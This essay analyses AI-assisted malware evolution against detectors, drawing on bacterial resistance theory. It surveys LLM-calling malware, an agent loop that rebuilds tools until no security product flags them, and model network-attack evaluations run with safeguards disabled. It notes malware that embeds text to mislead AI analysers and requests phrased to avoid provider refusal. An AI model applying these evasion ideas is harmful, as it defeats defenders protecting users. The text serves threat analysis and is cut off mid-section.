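# The evolutionary arms race between self-rewriting AI malware and learned detectors

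## Malware, detectors and evolution by selection

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal passwords, spy on the owner, or lock files until the owner pays. Security companies sell detectors, programs that decide whether a file or a running program is malicious, and malware authors respond by changing their programs until the detectors no longer flag them. This exchange has gone on since the 1980s, but both sides now have new tools. Many detectors use machine learning, in which a computer fits the decision rule to a large set of examples instead of an analyst writing it by hand. Some attackers use language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write working code, to rewrite their malware, in some cases from inside the malware while it runs.

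The contest between malware and detectors resembles the one between bacteria and antibiotics. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, but a few survive, and the drug works less and less well against their descendants. Medicine has much experience in slowing this process through stewardship, which means managing the use of drugs so that treatment works now and resistance spreads slowly. How much of that experience could help against malware depends on how similar the two contests are.

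### Three ways to catch one program

A hypothetical piece of ransomware arrives by email disguised as an invoice, encrypts every document it can reach, and then displays a demand for money.

The oldest way to detect malware is with a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies malware already known. An analyst gets a copy of the malware, finds a sequence of bytes that apparently occurs in no other file, and sends that sequence to every customer's scanner. A signature can also be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. According to course notes from Rutgers University, signatures are fast, rarely flag harmless software, and identify exactly which malware is on the machine. But somebody has to find the malware first, and a new version that doesn't match the signature gets through.

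A learned file detector checks the invoice more loosely. It converts the file into a list of numbers, and a model fitted to earlier examples turns the list into a score. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for such detectors, uses 2,568 numbers per file, including measures of its size, how random its bytes look, the text inside it, the layout of its headers and whether a publisher has certified it. An altered fake invoice may still look scrambled and uncertified, and so still get a high score. The detector's maker chooses the threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector flags.

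Joyce and colleagues built a benchmark from 3.2 million files collected over 64 weeks. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it when it was scanned a month or more after it first appeared. A model trained on this benchmark therefore learns what the antivirus industry has already worked out, with a delay.

Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, rather than what its file looks like. The program can run on the user's computer or in a sandbox, which is an isolated test machine. Malware disguised as an invoice, for example, still has to find and encrypt the user's documents, which a real invoice has no reason to do. This method works only if the program runs, and some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful there.

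Commercial products combine these methods, and still miss things. Joyce and colleagues took their files from VirusTotal, a service that runs each upload past about 70 antivirus products, and found 6,315 malicious files that not one product had flagged at first. (This isn't a miss rate. The team sampled ordinary malware up to a weekly quota, but gathered as many of the missed files as it could.)

### From packers to language models

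Malware authors were disguising their code long before language models existed. The simplest disguise is packing, in which a tool compresses or scrambles the program and attaches a small routine that unpacks it at launch. Packers date from the DOS era and also have legitimate uses, so a detector can't block every packed file. In EMBER2024, 99,235 of about 1.6 million malicious files are tagged with a known packer. This is probably an undercount because the tags depend on what antivirus products reported.

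Early encrypted viruses such as Cascade worked in a similar way, but their unscrambling routine stayed the same in every copy, so it could serve as the signature. Polymorphic malware, which dates from 1990 and a virus known as 1260, varies that routine as well, but the decrypted body stays the same. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a 2001 paper by Ször and Ferrie, explains that scanners ran the virus in a simulated processor until it had decrypted itself, and then looked for the familiar body.

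Metamorphic malware rewrites all of its code from one generation to the next, so it has no constant body to find. Some metamorphic viruses ran on DOS, and the first known one for 32-bit Windows was Apparition. Regswap, from December 1998, was a simple example, and Evol and Zperm introduced more complex methods in 2000. The number of possible forms was a poor guide to how hard a virus was to detect. The Ghost virus of May 2000 shuffled ten subroutines, which gave it 3,628,800 possible arrangements, but an ordinary search string could still find it. Ször and Ferrie observed that a virus writer might spend weeks or months on a new polymorphic virus that an analyst dealt with in a few minutes to a few days.

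All these engines follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Generative rewriting uses a language model to produce variants and has no such fixed set of rules. A variant differs in code from its predecessor but keeps its function. Madani (2024), in *Metamorphic Malware Evolution*, proposed replacing the rule-based engines, which make limited changes that static analysis can often spot, with language models. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (May 2026) cites real cases that Google had documented, including the malware family PROMPTFLUX.

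### How a population becomes resistant

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential survival. In the standard wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) finds the same core in most versions. In a counterexample from that paper that bears on malware, two variants leave equally many offspring on average, but one breeds twice as fast and so spreads, although a count of offspring shows no difference.

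Here is how the conditions play out with a drug. Suppose one bacterium in a million carries a mutation that lets it survive an antibiotic, and each dose kills 99% of the others. Write *r* for the number of resistant cells per sensitive cell. If both types regrow equally well between doses, each dose changes *r* to

*r*′ = *r* × (survival of resistant cells ÷ survival of sensitive cells) = *r* × (1 ÷ 0.01) = 100*r*.

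So *r* rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand after the first dose and one in a hundred after the second. After the third, the two types are equally common, and after the fourth, resistant cells outnumber sensitive ones by a hundred to one. The difference in survival between the two types is the selection pressure, and it changes the population without any individual cell having to respond to the drug.

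Whether contact with a threat triggers resistance in bacteria, or resistance mutations arise by chance beforehand, was once an open question. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, describe the 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück that settled it for one strain of *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. If contact with the virus triggered resistance, cultures grown separately should contain similar numbers of resistant cells. If mutations arise by chance beforehand, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation early in a culture's growth leaves hundreds of resistant descendants and a late one leaves a handful. The numbers did vary widely, with a variance of 40.8 to 3,498 among small separate cultures, compared with 3.8 to 27 for repeated samples from a single large culture. Later experiments, which *Fighting microbial drug resistance* reviews, extended the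 result to penicillin.

Population size also strongly affects how much resistance evolves. Gross, Yelin and colleagues (2024), in *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, let *E. coli* spread across a large plate with bands of rising ampicillin concentration. Within nine days the bacteria had reached the strongest band, and some were over 400 times as resistant as their ancestor. In small liquid cultures (0.12 and 0.6 millilitres), resistance stalled at about ten times the starting level, while in 8 millilitres it reached about 250 times. The small cultures had too few mutants for resistance to rise further, despite strong selection pressure.

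### What corresponds to what

| Bacteria and drugs | Malware and detectors | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Program code | An attacker can replace half the code at once |
| Mutation | Rewriting, by hand, by engine or by language model | Mutation is blind to its effect; an attacker can aim |
| Genes that pass between bacteria | Code that attackers share or sell | Attackers choose what to copy |
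| Drug | Detector | A drug molecule stays the same; companies retrain detectors |
| Host | Computer or network | Owners can wipe a computer and start again |
| Resistance | Evasion | Evasion holds against a particular detector at a particular date |
| Fitness: expected success in surviving and reproducing | Staying undetected while doing the task | Much malware does not need to spread |

The comparison in the row on shared genes is closer than it may look. Bacteria pick up resistance genes from their surroundings, as *Revisiting Antibiotic Resistance* describes. Similarly, the engine behind Zperm was available to other virus writers, and two of them built a new virus from it within months.

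Planning is the most obvious difference. A programmer who learns that a detector has flagged the fake invoice can work out why and change that part. Biologists would call this closer to Lamarck than to Darwin, since the change comes in response to the threat. (Biology isn't purely Darwinian either. About half of bacteria have CRISPR, which can store fragments of an attacking virus and pass them on to descendants.) Planning also weakens the link between population size and adaptation. The small cultures in the ampicillin experiment stalled because they lacked helpful mutations, whereas a competent programmer may be able to adapt a single copy in an afternoon.

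Malware variants need not descend from one another by copying, so heredity can't be assumed. Ször and Ferrie recall a polymorphic engine that made most scanners miss some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. If the owner kept replacing the detected files from backups, the missed ones could accumulate until they filled the machine. The virus would still not get better at evading detection as long as the engine drew a new disguise for each copy, because the offspring of an undetected copy would be no better hidden than any others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that evolution by selection requires the number of offspring a parent leaves to covary with the average character of those offspring, and here that covariance is zero.

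Heredity requires only resemblance, not exact copying. An attacker who records which variants went undetected and builds the next batch from them therefore restores heredity, with a log file carrying the inherited information as a genome would. A rebuild loop, an automated cycle in which detected malware is changed, rebuilt and redeployed, can do this without human supervision, but not if it starts from the same master copy each time and keeps no record.

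The detector also changes, because engineers can refit it to recent malware. This makes a learned detector more like an immune system than like a drug such as ampicillin, whose molecule is fixed. Lessons from antibiotic policy are therefore hard to apply here, since much of that policy exists because new drugs are slow to arrive.

### The argument that malware could evolve

At the Virus Bulletin conference in 2008, Ször, Iliopoulos and Adami argued that malware could undergo full Darwinian evolution, with no human designing the changes. They expanded the argument in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), starting from a distinction between cryptic variation, which changes how a program looks, and functional variation, which changes what it does. Polymorphic and metamorphic malware has only cryptic variation, so all its variants are equally fit against a detector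 that recognises behaviour, and one good behavioural rule catches them all.

Functional variation would change that, but random mutation is a bad way to get it. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimated that evolution needs roughly 10% to 40% of mutations to be harmless. Ordinary machine code tolerates random changes in only a fraction of a percent of its length. They argued that malware could get around this by taking in larger pieces of working code. Generation time would not be an obstacle. A laboratory population of *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to gain the ability to feed on citrate, and a computer virus could go through that many in weeks. They predicted that behavioural detection would quickly become ineffective against such malware.

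Iliopoulos and colleagues cited accidents as evidence that chance can help a virus. An error in Microsoft Word once garbled macro viruses (which live in documents) into thousands of variants, many of which could still replicate, and a corrupted copy of the CIH virus escaped most scanners. These accidents show that lucky changes happen, but not that such changes accumulate into anything complicated. The comparison with *E. coli* is also weaker than it sounds, because a generation counts towards adaptation only if something selects which variants survive. Iliopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, and that evolving malware might share some underlying feature that a detector could learn to find.

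*Flibi night* (Ferrie, 2011) analyses W32/Flibi, a real worm from about the same time whose author borrowed the idea of a genetic code so that random mutations might produce new behaviour. The mutations were often lethal, and random deletions would eventually leave a program that did little more than copy itself. Ferrie thought good generic detection would probably eliminate the worm before it could change beyond recognition.

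So the 2011 argument depends on a condition that has looked false for random mutation. Language models could change that because the code they write usually makes sense, which should raise the viable fraction, the share of new variants that still work. But a model that only rephrases the fake invoice's code produces cryptic variation, no matter how many variants it writes, because the program still encrypts the documents.

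### Lessons from immune systems

In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), a large group of biologists and computer scientists, looked at the same comparison from the defender's side and asked whether immune systems and computer defences share general principles. They acknowledged that natural selection moves in small steps, while engineers can in principle make large changes and plan ahead. In a later version they partly took this back, arguing that most software is built much as evolution builds organisms, by tinkering with old parts while keeping them compatible.

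They sort defences into five layers: avoiding exposure, blocking entry, detecting what gets in, limiting the damage and striking back. Some of the cheapest protections, such as bed nets against malaria, don't rely on detection.

Schrom and colleagues describe the fundamental problem as a difference in speed. Parasites breed faster than their hosts, and attackers can test many versions in private before releasing the best one. Vertebrates narrow the gap by spreading defence over trillions of cells, some of which undergo selection during a single infection. Schrom and colleagues suggest that computer defence could decentralise in a similar way, but warn that an attacker might forge any message between the parts.

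The group also draws a lesson from diversity. People differ in the molecules that display fragments of a parasite to the immune system, so a mutation that hides a parasite in one person may expose it in another. Computers are far more uniform, largely because standard products are cheaper. The group also suggests that a majority vote among several independent detectors with different sensitivities may handle false alarms better than a single detector.

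This kind of borrowing has precedent. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest, one of the group, and her colleagues built a system modelled on immunity that learned a computer's normal behaviour and reacted to departures from it. Most of the newer suggestions are hypotheses, though, and the paper ends nearly every topic with open questions, including what "fitness" should mean for a cyberattack. It also doesn't claim that one side must win. Attackers may give up or overwhelm the defence, both sides may use more resources than the prize is worth, or the defender may settle for living with a mild infection. Practitioners have tended to expect a stalemate. Cosoi (2013), in *On the cusp of evolutionary change*, invoked the Red Queen, biology's name for rivals who must keep changing just to hold their place.

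Immune systems adapt, as learned detectors do, but the methods for keeping a fixed defense effective come from antibiotic use and may not work for software. Two questions remain. Does malware that rewrites itself, or that AI agents rebuild after every detection, give attackers a lasting advantage over learned detectors? And which strategies of antimicrobial stewardship still work when attackers design the threat deliberately and the defense can learn?

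## What self-rewriting malware has been seen to do

Some malware contacts a language model from the victim's computer while it runs and immediately acts on the answer. Other malware never contacts a model, because the attacker's AI agents (language models that use tools and work through a task step by step) rebuild it before it reaches a victim. This lets the attacker test each variant and discard any that no longer work or that a detector flags, whereas a program that rewrites itself on the victim's computer usually releases its variants untested.

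Almost all public information about either kind comes from companies that sell AI models, security products or both. These companies see real attacks, which academics rarely do, but each sees only what passes through its own systems.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

PROMPTFLUX is the clearest example so far of malware built to rewrite itself with a language model. Google's analysts found it in early June 2025 and described it that November in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). It is a Windows script that hides behind a decoy installer and contacts Gemini, Google's language model, for new code that antivirus software won't recognise. In one version the author had disabled the self-update function, but the script still logged Gemini's answers. Another version requested a rewrite of its whole source code every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy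 itself to removable drives and shared folders.

Google labelled PROMPTFLUX experimental. Some of its features were unfinished, its author had limited the calls to Gemini, and the version Google found showed no ability to compromise a device or network. The file names suggested that the author was after money, but Google didn't link the malware to any known group. Google disabled the assets behind the malware.

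The hourly version has heredity because each version descends from the one before, whereas the older engines drew a new disguise for every copy. Each version therefore inherits mistakes as well as lucky changes. If each version replaces the last and 99% of rewrites work (an assumed figure, since Google gave no success rate), the chance that a line of descent is still running is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, after a day and 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 18%, after a week, even with no detector present. Every working version still does the same job, so this is cryptic variation. Google thought the rewriting was probably meant to get past signatures.

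The other malware families that Google described up to May 2026 use models for other jobs. The table includes HONESTCUE, from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026, and PROMPTSPY, from the May 2026 edition.

| Malware | What the model does | Does the model rewrite the malware? | Status Google gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Writes new versions of the program | Yes | Experimental |
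| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that find, steal and encrypt files | No | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | No | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the infected computer for secrets such as access keys | No | Observed in operations |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code that fetches and starts the next piece of malware | Only that stage | Probably proof of concept |
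| PROMPTSPY | Chooses taps and swipes on a phone's screen | No | No label |

Google saw PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT in real attacks, and neither one rewrites itself. APT28, a hacking group that the Russian government backs, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from the model instead of carrying them in its own file, so a signature based on the text of those commands would find nothing there. But it still gathers the victim's documents and sends them to the attacker's server, and behavioural detection can pick that up. (The same report lists FRUITSHELL, also seen in operations, which carries text meant to get past AI systems that analyse malware.)

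According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, researchers at New York University's engineering school developed PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. Counts of AI malware based on public sample collections will therefore include some prototypes.

HONESTCUE, which Google observed in September 2025, gives the model a narrower task than PROMPTFLUX does. Its main program doesn't change, and Gemini writes only the stage that fetches and starts another piece of malware. That stage runs in memory and leaves no payload on disk for a file detector to scan. Google Threat Intelligence Group also noted that the request to the model isn't malicious in itself, so a provider that sees only the request has little reason to refuse it.

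Google thought HONESTCUE was probably made by one person or a small group with limited technical expertise. The samples differed by small steps, and a single account had submitted them to VirusTotal, possibly to see which antivirus products would detect them. If so, someone was already running a slow loop of rebuilding and testing by hand, and giving defenders a copy of every attempt.

PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a phone. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and the model returns the next gesture to perform. ESET, which first identified it, reported that it used these gestures to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the malware's developers had designed it for a wider range of tasks. They had also made its Gemini access keys remotely replaceable, presumably in case Google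 revoked the originals. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no app containing it in its official store.

CLOSEDQUORUM, which the security company Cisco Talos described in September 2026, gives models even more control and runs without a human operator. It consults four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) before choosing its next action (TechSpot, *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*, 2026). In *The Closed Quorum*, Fetterman (2026) sees it as part of a shift in which attackers hand over more and more of an attack to software.

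PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM differ from PROMPTFLUX in that their code can stay the same while the model chooses a different sequence of actions on each device. This is closer to the functional variation proposed in the 2011 argument for evolving malware. It could in principle make behavioural detection harder, but the choices don't accumulate unless something records which ones worked, and a program that must steal passwords still has to access them somehow.

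### Malware that agents rebuild

Attackers can use a model in a simple way by having it pad a program with harmless code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found this in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. The model that wrote CANFAIL's padding left comments in the source code marking which blocks did nothing. LONGSTREAM contained 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

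Attackers used these model-written disguises in real operations, whereas PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. Google didn't report whether the padding fooled any detector. The padding might make a file look more ordinary to a learned detector, but a detector could also learn to recognise something as odd as 32 checks for daylight saving time.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the clearest public case of a full rebuild loop. The case is an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. One of the operators speaks Russian, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence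 companies.

The operators' own tools included two families of Windows malware, a browser password stealer and software for attacking phones. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the deployed malware and, when one did, changed the malware, rebuilt it and tried again. The operators had designed the agents to continue until no product flagged the tools, which then went to the servers that supplied live operations. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

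This loop seems to have everything that evolution by selection requires. The agents start from the version that a detector flagged, so the next version inherits most of it, and a new version is deployed only if it passes the test. The changes are also targeted, because the agents respond to a detection by trying to remove its cause. PROMPTFLUX, as Google described it, had no such test before a new version replaced the old one.

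Other products may still detect a version that evades the ones the agents checked, and so may the same products after an update. A version may also look harmless as a file but be exposed by its behaviour when it runs. Anthropic doesn't name the products or say how much of the test covered behaviour.

Anthropic concludes from the case that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that capable attackers can now get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them. Spies used to have to build new tools after every new detection, which took time and skilled people. If agents do the rebuilding, the attacker needs little time or labour to respond to each detection, while the defender still has to find the new version, analyse it and distribute a rule.

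That last claim needs its qualification, "at least in theory", because Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild took, how many the agents made or how often they succeeded. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the loop was faster than the detectors it faced. Anthropic's warning is also about static detections, which examine a file without running it, so it doesn't show that the loop defeated behavioural detection.

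Besides rebuilding their malware, the operators made some of their Windows malware block security updates on the victim's machine, so that its detector would not receive new signatures. This suggests that they still saw new signatures as a threat, since they would have had little reason to block them if they could always produce an undetected version in time.

Several of the largest thefts in the case had little to do with malware. The operators used stolen login details to enter the network of a North African government authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. They also took mail from at least eight organisations by tricking people into approving access to their email accounts. A detector that examines files has nothing to catch in either case, so the scale of the espionage doesn't show how well the rebuild loop worked.

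Most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's report used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack itself, often through several agents at once. Anthropic says the cases in the report are the most notable ones it found and aren't typical of misuse.

CyberInsider describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which an attacker used a group of agents to build and launch a campaign that stole thousands of login details in under six hours. The techniques were old, but the speed at which the agents combined them was new. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, who expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

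By November Google had seen agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that at least one attacker no longer needed a person to turn a new software patch into a working attack on computers that hadn't installed it. Google also found that the agent systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, but it expects their stealth to improve as the models do.

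A rebuild loop could involve the same trade-off between speed and staying hidden. An agent that rewrites a program quickly may leave recognizable patterns in the code, as the model behind CANFAIL did in its comments, and a learned detector can use patterns that persist from one variant to the next. GTG-20006's agents had a test that would reject some of these failures before release. The agents in Google's cases were doing a different job, and their operators may have valued speed more than staying hidden.

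### Twelve samples out of 405

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) suggests much less cause for alarm. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found 12 of them on customers' computers. The company's product raised an alert for all 12. The researchers also found between 15 and 20 of the samples in data from network firewalls and the company's cloud sandbox.

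Most of the other samples were prototypes. Some demanded ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money, and others attacked only the computer they ran on or private test networks. Security teams had uploaded some samples to test their own defences. Another group was ordinary malware that used the name of a popular AI product as bait. Unit 42 concluded that AI had changed how authors write malware but not how it runs, and that existing methods catch it.

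The 12 samples on customers' computers belonged to five families. Most of the samples were FunkSec, ransomware that analysts believe was written with help from a language model. Unit 42 counts seven builds of FunkSec from the first six days of January 2025 (its list of samples has eight) and treats that pace as a sign that a model helped. This is weak evidence because a human programmer can easily produce several builds of the same code in a week.

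The most widespread sample was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. The file detector did not flag it at first because it carried a valid publisher's certificate, a method of evasion that did not involve generative rewriting. Other checks still raised suspicion, because hardly any other software on those organisations' computers came from the same publisher and the file's contents were almost perfectly random, which suggests packing or encryption. A sandbox then confirmed that the app was malicious.

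Unit 42 and Anthropic can both be right about how dangerous AI malware is, most simply because their findings cover different periods. Unit 42 published in August 2026, but its data from customers' computers covers only December 2024 to June 2025. Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and HONESTCUE three months later. Anthropic disrupted the operations in its report between December 2025 and August 2026.

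The 12 samples also provide very little evidence about generative rewriting, because none of them, as Unit 42 describes them, calls a model or rewrites itself. FunkSec's developers used a model to help with the code before release. In other samples, the connection to AI was a lure or an earlier step in the attack. Catching all 12 shows that a detector can catch fairly conventional malware with an AI connection, which is a different test from the one GTG-20006's agents set themselves.

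Unit 42 searched for its 405 samples by hash, which creates another gap. A file's hash changes if even one byte changes, so a copy of PROMPTFLUX that had rewritten itself once would no longer match the sample on the list. This kind of search will miss more copies of a program that is better at rewriting itself.

The list also can't include malware that nobody has identified. A rebuild loop is meant to produce files that no security product flags, so a successful one stays out of every collection until someone discovers it another way. Some ordinary malware already goes unflagged at first, as files in EMBER2024 show. The list can therefore be accurate and still give a poor estimate of how much self-rewriting malware exists.

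The score of 12 out of 12 comes from a small sample, even for the kind of malware the test did cover. If a detector misses a share *m* of such malware and the samples are independent, it catches all 12 with probability (1 − *m*)¹². This probability is still about 5% when *m* is 22%, so by the usual statistical standard the true miss rate could be as high as about 22%. The samples aren't really independent, because most are builds of FunkSec. Counting each of the five families as one sample raises the limit to about 45%.

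Finally, the two companies look at different targets. Unit 42 saw broad, opportunistic attacks on the customers of one security company, with no concentration in any industry or country. GTG-20006 picked its victims carefully, and a few dozen organisations could easily be missing from one company's data. Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude but probably saw few of the alerts on victims' computers, so the rebuild loop's failures would be as hard for it to see as the successes are for Unit 42.

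Unit 42's study is still good evidence that public sample collections greatly exaggerate how much AI malware people encounter. Its observation about behaviour also fits the argument about cryptic variation. But the study can't establish an upper limit on how successful rebuild loops are, and no public count so far does.

### What stronger models can do

The malware that Google described mostly used small models built for speed and low cost. PROMPTFLUX called Gemini 1.5 Flash, PROMPTSPY called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and PROMPTSTEAL used an open model from the Qwen family. The agents in Anthropic's cases ran on stronger models, but Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Past malware may therefore be a poor guide to what attackers could do with the best models.

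In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with advice from the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had stronger defences than an earlier test network, and its designers had not planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, with no human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only that April.

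Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, an attacker could afford to fail many times or to have agents rebuild a tool repeatedly.

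The conditions favoured the models in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get from them. Thesis9 adds that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching the network, so the models had no need to hide or to replace tools that had been detected. The results show that the models can get through a hardened network, but not whether they could keep malware hidden from active defenders.

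## How fast new working variants appear

An attacker who wants to stay hidden from active defenders needs new variants that still work. Microbes get new variants through chance mutation. The expected number of new mutants with a particular mutation is the number of new individuals times the chance that each one acquires it.

### Population size times mutation rate

Bacteria copy their DNA very accurately. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* estimates the rate for *E. coli* at 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ mutations per base pair (one letter of DNA) per generation, based on 19 genomes from an experiment that ran for 40,000 generations. *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Dettman, Sztepanacz and Kassen, 2016) reports a similar rate, 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹, for a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people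 with cystic fibrosis.

When a population of *E. coli* produces a billion new cells each generation, an average of about 0.09 of those cells have a new mutation at a given letter of the genome, so such a mutant appears roughly once in eleven generations. A trillion new cells would include about 90. If changes at many different letters would each give resistance, the supply of resistant mutants is proportionally larger. The small cultures in the ampicillin experiment ran short of helpful mutations because they produced too few new cells.

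RNA viruses, which include influenza and HIV, mutate far faster than DNA viruses, partly because most of them don't proofread their copies. *Mechanisms of viral mutation* (Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap, 2016) gives rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ mutations per letter of the genome for each cell infected, against 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ for DNA viruses. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a billion infected cells produce about 10,000 mutants at every letter. In a single patient, HIV makes every possible one-letter change every day. Some of those changes protect it from AZT, the first approved HIV drug, which soon stopped working when doctors gave it alone.

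### When faster mutation does harm

Faster mutation produces more new variants of a microbe, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a type that mutates too often loses its best version.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains the error threshold, a limit the chemist Manfred Eigen found in 1971, using two types of organism. The better type leaves more offspring, but some of them carry a harmful mutation and so belong to the worse type. Each type's replacement rate is its number of offspring times the share that escape mutation. The better type disappears once its replacement rate falls below the other's.

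Here is a simple version. Suppose the best type leaves *s* offspring for every one that the others leave, and each copy picks up *U* harmful mutations on average. If the mutations fall at random, the chance that a copy has none is e^(−*U*). Ignore further damage to the other types, and assume that no mutation ever restores the best one. The best type then persists only if

*s* × e^(−*U*) > 1, which means *U* < ln *s*.

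For a tenfold advantage, the limit is ln 10, or about 2.3. At that point only one copy in ten is intact, which cancels the advantage. Raising the advantage to a hundredfold only doubles the limit, to 4.6.

The limit for each letter is ln *s* divided by the length of the genome, which *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* presents as the central result of this theory. A genome of 10,000 letters with a tenfold advantage could therefore tolerate about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ harmful mutations per letter, not far above the rates of the fastest RNA viruses. *Error thresholds in a mutation-selection model with Hopfield-type fitness* cites several experiments in which RNA viruses survived a moderate increase in their mutation rate but died out after a larger one.

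The formula assumes a very simple fitness landscape (the assignment of a fitness to every possible version), in which one version is good and all others are equally bad. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, warns that the landscape determines whether a threshold exists and where. He also points out that this one unrealistically contains no lethal mutations. So 2.3 illustrates the idea but depends on the formula's assumptions.

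A population can lose its best type without dying out. Bull and colleagues show that it goes extinct when even its best type leaves fewer than one intact offspring on average. This extinction limit is the more useful of the two for studying malware that rewrites itself without testing the result. A program that leaves one successor per generation averages fewer than one working successor unless every rewrite works. If 80% of rewrites work, each working version has to leave an average of 1.25 rewritten copies to keep the population steady. PROMPTFLUX's attempts to copy itself to other drives might have supplied the extra copies. A rebuild loop that tests variants before release largely avoids the problem, because a broken build only wastes some computing time and the last working version is still available.

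### Bacteria that mutate faster and benefit

Some bacteria do gain from a higher mutation rate. Mutator strains, which mutate much faster than normal, are common in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. To measure how much faster, Dettman and colleagues grew 36 lines of *P. aeruginosa* for about 2,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from one randomly chosen cell so that selection had little chance to remove mutations. The 34 normal lines averaged about 1.5 mutations each. The two lines that couldn't repair mismatched DNA letters gained 399 each, and their rate of one-letter changes was 267 times normal.

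This still leaves mutators well below the limit in the simple model. The table gives the average number of new mutations per genome, calculated from figures by Dettman and colleagues and by Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap. The last column assumes that mutations occur at random.

| Population | New mutations per genome, per generation or cell infection | Copies with no new mutation |
|---|---|---|
| *P. aeruginosa*, normal | 0.0006 | 99.9% |
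| *P. aeruginosa*, mutator | 0.16 | 85% |
| HIV in blood plasma | 0.6 | 56% |
| HIV DNA inside infected cells | 40 | Almost none |

The drawback of a mutator's much larger supply of mutants is that about 15% of its offspring carry new mutations, though not all of these are harmful. That can be worth accepting for a bacterium that has just moved from soil or water into a lung, where many of its old traits no longer suit it. In the mutator lines, swaps between chemically similar DNA letters became 592 times as common, but other swaps became only 13 times as common, so a mutator gains little if it needs one of those other swaps.

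The two HIV rows show the same process used against the virus. Human cells make enzymes that edit the virus's DNA, and Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap attribute 98% of HIV's mutations to them. Many of the edited genomes can't produce working virus and never reach the blood. But some are only lightly edited and still work, and these may even help the virus adapt.

### Change before the drug, change after the detection

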